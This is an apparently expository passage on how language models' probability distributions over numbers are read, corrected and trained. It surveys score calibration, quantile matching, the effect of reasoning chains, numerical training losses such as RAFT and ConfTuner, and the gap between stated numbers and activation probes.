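Asato and colleagues use a model's random numbers to correct its scores. They average the probabilities it gives each score over ten requests for a random number, and call the result $P_{\text{random}}$. If $U$ is the equal probability that each score should have had, the corrected probability of score $y$ is

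$$\tilde P(y)\propto P(y)\left(\frac{U}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Suppose a model, asked for a random score from 1 to 5, writes 3 with probability 0.4 instead of the uniform 0.2. With $\lambda=1$, the correction halves the weight of 3 in every judgement before renormalising. Measuring this preference for 3 requires no labelled data, but the researchers chose $\lambda$ using between 208 and 1,500 labelled examples per task.

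They scored texts by the mean and tested five open models. In the version below, the request for a random number followed the instructions for the judging task. The figures are average rank correlations with human scores:

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of responses | 0.130 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.619 | 0.715 |
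| Sentence relatedness | 0.563 | 0.617 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose from 0.75 to 0.78. The correction also reduced bias in some cases. Llama's mean scores for summaries had an average squared error of 4.86, equivalent to being 2.2 points off on a scale from 1 to 5, and the correction reduced it to 1.12.

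The method did little for helpfulness ratings. Most of the models gave most responses a 3, although people often gave a 4. But the models didn't favour 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction raised the probability of 3 further. Asking for random numbers can't reveal a preference that appears only while judging. Allowing a stronger correction, with $\lambda$ up to 10 instead of 1, lowered the average correlation on summaries from 0.380 to 0.314, because the value of $\lambda$ that worked best on the labelled examples didn't carry over to the test set.

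### Matching human scores

Quantile matching uses human ratings to correct the scale as a whole. If 70% of a judge's scores are 4 or lower and 70% of human scores are 3 or lower, a judge's 4 becomes a 3. In symbols, with $F_J$ and $F_H$ for the shares of judge and human scores at or below a given value,

$$g(v)=F_H^{-1}\bigl(F_J(v)\bigr)$$

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 correction methods using four judges, including GPT-5, on five datasets with five-point scales. Quantile matching ranked first overall and reduced the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points. They also tried a version for full score distributions, which converts each possible score with $g$, keeps its probability, and can then take the mean. This version had the same absolute error, but its scores followed the overall distribution of human scores slightly more closely.

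Between 100 and 200 labelled examples were usually enough. Across the methods that learn from examples as they arrive, the error was typically about 9% above the run's lowest error after 100 examples and 5% to 6% above it after 200. More data didn't help on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own scoring guide and no method worked well.

Quantile matching can't reverse the order of two single scores, because the higher score never converts to a lower value than the other score does. But it can reverse the order of two distributions' means. Suppose the conversion turns 3 into 2 and 4 into 3, and leaves 1 and 5 unchanged. A text with half its probability on 1 and half on 5 keeps its mean of 3. A text with 0.9 on 3 and 0.1 on 4 has its mean drop from 3.1 to 2.1, so it now ranks below the first text.

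Matching the spread of human scores can also raise the squared error. If judge and human scores have the same average, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the average squared error is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.5$, close to the study's median rank correlation of 0.49, the error is $\sigma^2$, no better than giving every text the average human score. Moving each score halfway towards that average would reduce the error to $0.75\sigma^2$, but the scores would then have half the spread of the human ones. Getting the most accurate score for each text therefore requires a different correction from getting a realistic distribution of scores.

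## How reasoning before the answer changes the distribution

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning becomes part of the text before the number, so the number's token probabilities are conditional on it. In another run, the model might reason differently and give a different number with the same certainty.

### One chain and all chains

Suppose a couple asks a model how many of their 100 guests will come to a wedding abroad. The model is equally likely to write any of three chains of thought. One starts from the price of flights and ends at 20, a second starts from the usual turnout at weddings and ends at 60, and a third starts from the replies so far and ends at 70. At the end of each chain, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the number that chain reached.

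If the model happens to write the chain about flights, a reading of the token probabilities shows a near-certain 20. Over all three chains, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is about 22. In symbols, the overall distribution averages the conditional ones:

$$P(k)=\sum_c P(c)\,P(k\mid c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability of writing chain $c$, and $P(k\mid c)$ is the probability of the number $k$ after that chain. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the variation between chains reasoning uncertainty and describes it as token-level randomness that builds up over the steps of an argument.

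Two standard laws connect a single reading to the whole. By the law of total expectation, the overall mean is the average of the means after each chain:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]=\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid c]\bigr]$$

The law of total variance splits the overall variance into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_c\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid c]\bigr)}_{\text{between chains}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid c)\bigr]}_{\text{within a chain}}$$

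*ALARM* (2025), which uses language models to detect anomalies, applies the same split to its models' reasoning. In the wedding example, the variance between chains is (30² + 10² + 20²)/3 ≈ 467. If the standard deviation after each chain is 1 guest, the variance within a chain is 1, so a single reading captures about 0.2% of the total variance.

Averaging the chains' means gives the overall mean, but averaging their medians doesn't necessarily give the overall median. Each chain's median is also its number, and these medians average to 50, but the overall median is 60. It has to be computed from the combined distribution.

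Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem, because the model then writes the same chain of reasoning every time, perhaps the one that ends at 20, and the other two never appear.

The overall mean may also differ from the mean from a prompt that asks for the number alone. Such a prompt produces a separate distribution, and ordinary training doesn't force that distribution to equal the average over reasoning chains.

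### Narrower distributions from judges

When GPT-4o scored one response at a time in tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, the spread of its score distribution was 0.103 without a written explanation and 0.039 when it wrote one first. The models used as judges were also usually less accurate after explaining. When the mean of the distribution was used as the score, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases (four judges, five tests and two ways of scoring).

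Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening. The mean helps mainly by breaking ties, and a sharper distribution has less information to break them with. Pairwise ranking was the exception because the mean had added little there in the first place.

The experiment compared an immediate answer with the reading after one chain of reasoning. It didn't average over several chains, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes the overall mean worse or whether one chain is too noisy.

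Results in *REAL* also suggest that, after reasoning, the mean is only slightly better than the written score. For an untrained Qwen3-8B judge, the correlation with reference scores was 0.436 for the written score and 0.437 for the mean. The gain was somewhat larger for Prometheus-2-7B, from 0.591 to 0.607.

The distribution sharpens partly because the answer often repeats something the model has already written. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this on models that take images as well as text. For 200 mathematical questions about images, a model reasoned and answered, then did so again with all the earlier text still in view. The first answer had some uncertainty, but after one round the probability of the answer was close to 1. On another set of questions, the final answer had a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned it more often, even when it was wrong.

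If a model's reasoning ends with "so about 20 guests", a high probability for "20" in the answer mainly shows that the model can copy its own conclusion. One could instead read the probabilities where the reasoning first names a number, but they would still depend on everything the model had written before that point.

### Better confidence estimates from longer reasoning

Reasoning can also improve the number itself. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave 270 questions to DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model trained to reason, and had it write an answer and a percentage confidence for each. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or adding "Wait," to make the model continue.

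The AUROC described earlier measures how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it rose from 0.56, barely better than chance, to 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

They also compared one chain with ten short answers that used about the same number of tokens in total. They grouped the ten answers by meaning, took the most common meaning as the final answer, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the groups.

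| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC, all | AUROC, facts | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Written confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Entropy of ten answers, no reasoning | 218 | 37% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For the same number of tokens, the chain of reasoning gave more correct answers, but the ten short answers better showed which answers to distrust. On mathematics, the written confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to show this almost as well as the entropy did.

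The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changed accuracy on them (51% without it and 53% with it). Their higher AUROC must therefore come almost entirely from better confidence estimates.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own confidence and has to explore possible answers before it can estimate that confidence. In support, they showed a second model only the reasoning chains, and it could reconstruct similar confidence levels. The chains therefore contain enough information to explain the first model's confidence levels, but this doesn't rule out that its activations held useful information that it failed to report without reasoning.

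The results also show how a narrow distribution can be a good sign. A long chain about the wedding might consider flights, usual turnout and replies, and settle on 50. The model would then put nearly all its probability on 50, just as it did on 20 after the short chain. You can't tell from one reading whether the number is a considered compromise or an arbitrary choice, but you can by sampling a few more chains. If they all end near 50, the model's estimate is at least stable.

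### Training a judge to reason and to use the mean

*TRACT* combines reasoning with training on numerical error. The judge writes a chain that ends with a fixed phrase, "So the overall score is", which marks where to read the probabilities. Its estimate is the mean after one sampled chain. Training penalises the squared error of this mean, along with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the text. These are the average correlations with reference scores on four tests, for judges built from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

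| | Ordinary loss, written score | Loss with squared error, mean |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.488 | 0.623 |
| Reasoning | 0.557 | 0.650 |

Reasoning helped in both columns, but less than changing the loss and the estimate did. With the numerical loss, it made almost no difference on the test most similar to the training data (0.932 without reasoning and 0.931 with it). Most of the gain came from MT-Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.555.

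The gain also depended on whose reasoning the judge learned from. A judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning chains had a typical error of 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's chains for the training texts, but 0.63 when it wrote its own. TRACT therefore has this judge write new chains, replaces its scores with the reference scores, and trains a fresh copy of the original model on the result. The error was then 0.45 with either set of chains. Without this second stage, the correlation was 0.556, lower than the 0.623 for the judge that didn't reason.

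One comparison in the same study complicates the claim that the mean adds little after reasoning. A judge trained on the self-written chains with the ordinary loss had a correlation of 0.521 for its written scores and 0.617 for its means. The training data may explain the difference. The reference scores replaced the scores that the chains had led to, so similar chains could be paired with a 3 in one example and a 4 in another. A judge can lower its ordinary loss on such examples by spreading its probability across those scores.

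### The cost of one reading or many

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation between chains, meaning the standard deviation of their conditional means. If a chain takes 500 tokens, the three main procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | What it estimates | Random error | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, one reading | mean of the immediate answers | none | 1 |
| One chain, one reading | mean over all chains | τ | 500 |
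| $K$ chains, one reading each, averaged | mean over all chains | τ/√K | 500 × K |

The immediate answer has no random error because we read its whole distribution, but it may be a worse estimate if the question needs several steps. In the wedding example, $\tau$ is 21.6, so one chain's estimate typically differs from the overall mean by about 22 guests. Averaging 25 chains reduces this to 4.3 guests and takes 12,500 tokens.

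If an interface hides the token probabilities during reasoning, as OpenAI's does, one can average the written numbers instead. The random error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\omega^2}{K}}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the average variance within a chain. With $\omega=1$ in the example, the error is still 4.3, so the token probabilities would have added almost nothing. They matter more if the model remains unsure after it has reasoned.

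Averaging more chains helps only if they give different estimates. For the Mistral judge trained in *REAL*, averaging ten chains instead of one raised the correlation from 0.679 to 0.681 and lowered the root mean squared error from 0.968 to 0.964. Averaging ten chains removes nine tenths of the variance between them, so these errors imply a $\tau$ of roughly 0.1 points on a five-point scale, which is too little for a second chain to be worth sampling.

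*TRACT* also did about as well with one chain as with several. A judge trained with the ordinary loss improved when the researchers averaged more of its written scores, but it always did worse than a single reading from TRACT. Running ten chains on a small sample of questions takes little compute and gives an estimate of $\tau$ that can inform the choice of $K$.

Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the chains share. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that reason before they choose between two responses or declare a tie. They found the token probabilities for the vote "sharply peaked" after each chain, so they ignored them and counted votes from up to 20 chains. A majority vote gives the same result for 5 to 4 as for 9 to 0, but the average vote, counting 1 for one response and −1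 for the other, is 0.11 for the first split and 1 for the second.

On pairs that tested factual accuracy, going from four to twelve chains made Gemini 2.5 Flash's majority vote slightly worse, raising its average absolute error from 0.615 to 0.647. The correct label was a tie for 53% of these pairs, but the majority vote gave a tie for only about 6%. More votes made the result more stable but did not correct this bias against ties.

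Dadkhahi and colleagues therefore fitted a small statistical model to the vote counts, using 5% of each dataset as labelled examples. The model's error was 0.487 with four chains and 0.451 with twelve, and more chains usually added little. The labelled examples show how often the judge misses ties. Majority voting doesn't use this information, so using the full vote counts doesn't explain the whole gap between the methods. The main comparison methods did not include the plain average of the votes.

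It may be possible to measure a reasoning judge's uncertainty with less compute. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained a linear probe on judges' internal activations. The probe's estimates were better calibrated than those from written confidence or repeated runs, and took about a tenth of the compute.

### Disagreement between people

Researchers sometimes want a distribution to show how much people would disagree about a text. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of human raters would apply a label, such as hate speech. They tested ordinary chat models with and without a chain of thought, and compared them with DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason through rewards for verifiably correct answers.

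On texts that divided the raters, a chain of thought improved the chat models' estimates in 70% of settings. The R1 models did worse than the chat models overall. For ratings of how helpful a response was, with no examples in the prompt, the average error in the predicted share was 0.272 without reasoning, 0.202 with a chain of thought and 0.240 for the R1 models. In the sample of reasoning that Ni and colleagues read, the R1 models' reasoning mostly assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models' reasoning took raters' different backgrounds into account.

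They also tried sampling ten answers and using the frequency of each label as the predicted share. On the divisive texts, asking the model for the share directly was better in 98% of comparisons. When sampling, they prompted the model for the most likely human label, so a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split should give the majority label all ten times. The spread between reasoning chains measures how much the model's own answers vary, which can be zero even when people disagree.

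Reasoning can make a model's estimates vary more from person to person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Ministral 3 predict individual people's survey answers. Reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but it brought the variance of the predictions closer to that of the real answers. For Gemma 4, the ratio of predicted to actual variance rose from 0.83 to 0.93. This variance is between respondents, so it can grow even if the model becomes more certain about each one. Predictions took 3 to 21 times as long with reasoning.

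On commercial models, "without reasoning" can mean "with less reasoning". *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting, while OpenAI's "none" setting turns reasoning off. It also found that the number of reasoning tokens billed per request differed greatly between providers, even at their lightest reasoning settings. Comparisons between models are therefore easier to interpret if they report reasoning token counts.

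## Training models to give better number distributions

Reading, summarising and correcting a number distribution all start from the probabilities a model already gives. Someone who can change the model's weights and has questions with known answers can also train it to give better probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss, which ignores numerical distance. Newer losses account for distance, but after training with several of them, the spread of the distribution no longer reflects uncertainty.

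### Near and far mistakes

Suppose a customer gave a product 4 stars. A model that reads the review assigns 0.15 to "1", 0.15 to "3", 0.60 to "4" and 0.10 to "5". One training step with cross-entropy changes the logit of each number $k$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb{1}[k=y]-p_k$$

where $y$ is the true number and the first term is 1 for that number and 0 for the rest. Because "1" and "3" have the same probability, the step lowers both by the same amount, although 1 star is three times as far from the truth. The table compares this step with those of two other losses, the squared error of the mean and the average distance from the true rating.

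| Number | Probability | Cross-entropy | Squared error of the mean | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.375 | −0.345 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.075 | −0.045 |
| 4 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.300 | +0.420 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.150 | −0.030 |

Both alternatives lower "1" at least five times as strongly as "3". The squared error of the mean also wrongly raises "5", because the mean is 3.5 and a little more weight on 5 would bring it closer to 4.

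### RAFT: training the mean

Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, train on the squared error of the mean. Their method, RAFT, uses a grid $G$ of candidate numbers:

$$L_{\text{RAFT}}=\Bigl(y-\sum_{k\in G}k\,p_k\Bigr)^2$$

They also prove that fine-tuning with cross-entropy and then taking the mean (the RAIL method) may not be enough. On a scale from 0 to $N$, a model's distribution can be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while its mean has a squared error of at least $(N/4)^2\varepsilon$. With $N=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the mean can be off by at least 2.5 points.

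RAFT doesn't renormalise, so probability on tokens outside the grid adds nothing to the estimate. This lets a grid of 1 to 5 produce estimates below 1, which is where some sentence pairs should score. The estimate therefore has to be calculated the same way after training as during it. If a trained model gives probability 0.2 to "1" and 0.8 to a word, its estimate is 0.2, and renormalising would change that to 1.

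These are root mean squared errors for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The separate head is a small addition that outputs a number directly, and here the researchers trained it together with the model.

| Dataset | Untrained, greedy | Cross-entropy, greedy | Cross-entropy, mean | Separate head | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless reviews | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Personal care reviews | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
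| Music reviews | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sentence similarity | 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Most of the improvement comes from the squared-error loss, which is also used to train the head. Using number tokens instead of a head lowers the error by only another 0.01 to 0.03. Taking the mean after cross-entropy training usually helped, but on wireless reviews it made this model's predictions worse.

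### ConfTuner: training confidence percentages

*ConfTuner* trains the percentage that a model writes after an answer. It needs no true confidence values, only whether each answer was right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$). With $q_i$ for the probability of writing the confidence $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

This loss is the model's expected Brier score if it sampled its percentage from its own distribution. If answers of a certain kind are right 67% of the time, the loss is lowest when all the probability is on "67".

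The researchers trained on one set of multi-step questions and tested the models' written percentages on five sets. The average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. The gains were uneven, with Qwen's error on school mathematics falling only from 0.131 to 0.130. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into digits, so it has no single token for 67, but the same loss works on a scale from 0 to 9.

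### Distances between digits

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, keep cross-entropy and add a penalty for distance at every position that holds a number token. One version of their number token loss uses the average distance:

$$L=-\log p_y+\lambda\sum_d p_d\,\lvert d-y\rvert$$

Here $d$ runs over the number tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version uses squared error. The paper reports better performance in models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) replaces the distance with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two numbers are.

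*HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behavior, reports that the penalty adds about 1% to computation. On this benchmark, fine-tuning with the penalty did better than plain fine-tuning on both numeric and probability questions.

But a penalty on single digits ignores place value. If the answer is 100 and each digit is a token, 101 and 200 get the same penalty because each has one digit that is off by one. Chen and colleagues, who give this example, found that the number token loss had little benefit on their 100 tabular tasks, where its two versions changed the error of the mean from 0.533 to 0.531 and 0.532.

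Their own remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model samples complete numbers and the reward for each is its negative squared error. This lowered the error of the mean to 0.515, compared with 0.556 for an ordinary head that outputs one number and 0.544 for one that outputs a histogram.

The contrast was larger for the running times of GPU programs. Further fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised a trained model's error from 1.1 to 16, and the distance penalties raised it to between 24 and 560. Reinforcement learning left the error at 1.1 and improved the rank correlation from 0.54 to 0.60, but the model's squared error was still no better than that of always predicting the average.

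### What each loss does to the spread

Suppose a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right 70% of the time, and we train its confidence with the label 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If training succeeds completely, each loss leads to a different distribution:

| Loss | Distribution with the lowest expected loss | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.7 on "100", 0.3 on "0" | 70 |
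| Squared error of the mean (RAFT) | any distribution with a mean of 70 | 70 |
| Average squared error (ConfTuner) | all on "70" | 70 |
| Average distance, without cross-entropy | all on "100" | 100 |

Cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce the spread of the labels. RAFT constrains only the mean, so putting half the probability on "40" and half on "100" would score as well as putting all of it on "70". ConfTuner removes the spread, so a weighted mean would add nothing if the model were perfectly trained. Minimizing the average distance to the labels moves the probability to their median, which is 100 here. The number token loss combines this distance with cross-entropy, so its result lies somewhere between the full spread of the labels and the median alone.

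The reward that Chen and colleagues use has the same form as ConfTuner's loss. With $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for the mean and variance of the model's distribution, and $\mu^*$ and $\sigma_*^2$ for those of the true values, the expected squared error of a sampled number is

$$(\mu-\mu^*)^2+\sigma^2+\sigma_*^2$$

A model can lower this by reducing $\sigma^2$ to zero, even when the true value is uncertain. During training, the entropy of the model's distribution fell by more than half. Chen and colleagues warn that this harms uncertainty estimates, and based on the formula, better tuning probably wouldn't prevent it.

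The CRPS, the forecasting score described earlier, avoids this trade-off. It takes distance into account, and its expected value is lowest only for the true distribution. In the star-rating example, a model that gives the correct "4" a probability of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the other 0.4 is on "3" and 0.48 if it is on "1". *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* shows how to train with the CRPS using the probabilities along a few paths through the digit tree, without sampling any answers.

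The same work handles labels that give only a range $A$, such as a test result reported as "above 30", by training on the total probability of the range:

$$L=-\log\sum_{k\in A}p_k$$

If the label is "440 to 449", this loss trains the model on the first two digits but not the third. Ordinary fine-tuning would need a single number, such as 445, and the model would learn to write 445 too often. Such labels are common; about a third of the heart-safety measurements in the study were only bounds.

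### Decoding-based regression

Song and Bahri keep the cross-entropy loss and change how the model writes numbers. They attach a small decoder to any network that turns its input into a list of features. The decoder writes each number one token at a time, starting with the sign, then the exponent, then the leading digits (the mantissa). In a version of this format for code, 72.5 becomes +, −, 1, 7, 2, 5, meaning $+10^{-1}\times725$. Constrained decoding allows only valid tokens at each position, so every output is a number. The format covers very large and very small values without rescaling the data.

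Their theoretical guarantee concerns values between 0 and 1 written with $k$ binary digits. If $f$ is the true density, $f'$ its slope and $N$ the number of training examples, the expected squared error of the learned density, added up over the whole range, is approximately

$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy+\frac{2^k}{N}$$

The two terms are the errors described earlier, one from coarse ranges and one from having few examples in each range. Their sum is lowest when $2^{3k}$ is proportional to $N$, so the best number of binary digits rises by one when the number of examples grows about eightfold.

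The result assumes a smooth density and a decoder that can fit any distribution over the digit strings. With 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the decoder did better than the formula predicted. Song and Bahri suggest that training favours smooth distributions, which keeps the decoder from fitting noise.

On real-world tabular data, the decoder ranked items better than an ordinary head on most tasks. On synthetic functions, the two were close. With five inputs, Kendall's correlation was 0.896 for the decoder and 0.891 for the head. With twenty inputs, it was 0.861 for the decoder and 0.868 for the head.

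The decoder's advantage is clearer for whole distributions. Song and Bahri compared it with a head that outputs a mixture of bell curves, using the average negative log density of the true values (lower is better). The decoder scored better on 7 of the 11 datasets in their main results. Its worst score was 0.58, while the mixture's was 7.49.

Song and Bahri also trained the decoder to write each number several times and took a majority vote at each position to limit the outliers that wrong exponents cause. This reduced the error of the mean.

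Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, apply the method to programs. Their 300-million-parameter model reads source code or a description of a neural network and predicts memory use, running time or accuracy. The rank correlation between predicted and measured values was above 0.9 for the peak memory of Python solutions to contest problems, and averaged above 0.5 across 24 programming languages.

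They also tested the decoder against heads that output a number directly, on the accuracy of neural networks:

| Output | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Direct number | 0.478 |
| Direct number, with each dataset rescaled to 0–1 | 0.717 |
| Decoder | 0.800 |

The training data mixed accuracies recorded on very different scales, which favours a format that needs no rescaling. The networks also differed in structure, though not in their number of layers, so the output format may not explain the whole gap.

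GPT-5-Thinking, a much larger model, ranked programs less accurately than the small trained model on all four datasets tested, even when prompted with up to about 50 solved examples. Running it for the comparison cost about $80, while training the small model cost about $40.

### RELISH: tokens against a direct output

A separate head usually receives only a crude summary of the model's activations, such as their average over all tokens. Su and Lease built a head called RELISH that starts from a learned vector and updates it three times, each time using the activations at every input token. A final linear step turns the vector into a number. The language model stays frozen.

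They compared it with token-based methods on six datasets, covering sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality, using four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned a model, they used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The error in the table is the root mean squared error as a percentage of the scale's length, so 10% is half a point on a scale from 0 to 5.

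| Method | What is trained | Pearson correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | nothing | 0.550 | 25.1% |
| RAIL | nothing | 0.560 | 25.5% |
| Written number | adapters, cross-entropy | 0.572 | 18.9% |
| RAIL | adapters, cross-entropy | 0.618 | 17.9% |
| Simple two-layer head | head | 0.563 | 17.8% |
| RAFT | adapters, squared error | 0.661 | 15.7% |
| RELISH | head | 0.729 | 12.6% |

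Predicting through number tokens therefore works less well than the best direct output, though RAFT still beats a simple head. But RAFT did best with fewer than 256 training examples, and RELISH did better above 512. This fits with RELISH having more to learn, since its head starts from random weights, while RAFT starts from number tokens that already have a meaning.

Su and Lease trained the heads, but not RAFT, with rescaled targets and a loss less sensitive to outliers. RELISH still performed best when they trained it on squared error. RELISH outputs a single number, so it gives no range or probability of exceeding a threshold. They suggest adding outputs for several quantiles but did not test this.

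### Predicting a judge's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained base models to predict how a language-model judge would score their own answers. After each answer, the model writes a digit from 0 to 9 for each of five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The judge, GPT-5.4, scores the same answer. Training alternates between two phases:

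1. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that the judge scores highly and for predictions close to the judge's scores.
2. The researchers replace the predicted digits with the judge's and fine-tune on those digits only, so this phase doesn't train the answer itself.

The accuracy score is $(1-\text{MAE}/9)^2$, where MAE is the average absolute error over the five digits. Given only a few examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.632, which corresponds to an error of about 1.8 points. Training on 160 different prompts, each used many times, raised the score to 0.731, or an error of about 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning alone, with about 5,000 prompts, reached 0.675. The improvement also held with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judges.

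Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was mostly present before training. Part of their evidence is that the untrained model had the judge's digit among its five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But judges give mostly middling scores, so a model that always favoured the middle digits would also beat 50%. The answers also changed during training, and better answers may have scores that are easier to predict.

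The second phase also distorts the distribution, and so affects its mean, because it picks training examples evenly from low, middle and high scores. If 0s and 1s make up 5% of the judge's scores but a fifth of the training examples, training with cross-entropy makes the model give them too much probability when the score is uncertain.

### Labels, weights and compute

| Method | Labels | What training changes | Main cost |
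|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | true numbers | model weights or adapters | scoring every number on the grid |
| ConfTuner | right or wrong, for the model's own answers | model weights | generating the answers |
| Number token loss | true numbers | model weights | about 1% on top of fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning on squared error | true numbers | model weights | 4 to 16 sampled numbers per example |
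| Decoding-based regression | true numbers | a small decoder and its network | at most 20 minutes on one older GPU for most tabular tasks |
| RELISH | true numbers, ideally more than 512 | 3.4 to 3.7 million added weights | one pass through the model per example |
| Judge-score prediction | a judge's scores | model weights | sampling answers and paying the judge |

All of these methods need access to a model's weights or activations, which rules out most commercial models. Confidence estimates are a partial exception, because an open model trained with ConfTuner can rate the answers of a closed model such as GPT-4o.

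### Whether the estimate is still the model's own

Fine-tuning a model's number distribution builds on what the model learned earlier. RAFT starts with exactly the estimate that RAIL would read from the model before fine-tuning. When Lukasik and colleagues started from random weights instead, the smaller Gemma model's error on wireless reviews rose from 0.47 to 1.85, and a separate head did better, with an error of 0.94.

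Training changes the estimates themselves, though. It halved the 9-billion-parameter model's error on the same reviews, from 0.89 to 0.45, by moving many of the estimates towards the ratings that customers had given. This is useful for predicting ratings, but it defeats the purpose if one wants to study the model. For example, if a researcher wants to know whether a model marks down essays by non-native speakers, fine-tuning it on teachers' grades would replace the model's tendencies with the teachers'.

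After training a model with LoRA adapters, one can still read its original distribution just by switching off the added weights. RELISH, like probes of a model's activations, leaves the token probabilities unchanged, but its own output still depends on the labels used to train it.

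## When the stated number, the distribution and the activations disagree

Suppose a researcher asks an open-weight model what share of mortgages in a certain county are overdue. The model writes "2%", but the mean of its probability distribution over numbers is 2.6%. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from the language model's activations, gives 3.4%. It isn't obvious which of these numbers, if any, is the model's estimate.

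Different definitions of belief favour different readings. Under the behavioural definition in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), a model believes a claim if it consistently asserts it when asked directly, which favours the stated number. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. They look for an internal representation that tracks the truth and that the model uses to produce its output, which favours the activations. The number distribution lies between the two, and Wagner and Abend's argument against treating token probabilities as beliefs applies directly to it.

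### What can separate the readings

- Rounding and ties: because of the preference for round numbers described earlier, two counties can both get "2%" although the distribution or the activations place one higher.
- Reticence: post-training that discourages invented facts may also discourage educated guesses. The model might then write a safe national average even if its activations hold information about the county.
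- The question itself: a question adds text to the conversation and so changes the activations. A reading taken afterwards may describe a state that the question produced.
- The probe's training: a probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up information that the model never uses in its answers.

### County and company statistics

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025, *Revealing economic facts*) compared the numbers that language models wrote with estimates from probes, using statistics that have published values. Their main model, Llama 3 8B, completed prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The probe was a linear formula applied to the activations at the last token of the prompt. They tested it on counties in states absent from its training data.

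For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the written numbers ranked counties as well as the probe did, or better. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe was much better. Across the county and company statistics, the probe's rank correlation with the true values was about 0.16 higher on average, for both this model and one with 70 billion parameters. The written numbers clustered on a few values, except for population, which the model often recalled exactly. The probe's estimates were inexact but did not cluster.

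Buckmann and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made the models less willing to guess, though they did not test this. A reasoning model was not consistently more accurate than the ordinary model it was built from, even though it wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model. However, it did much better on the three county statistics that the ordinary model ranked worst.

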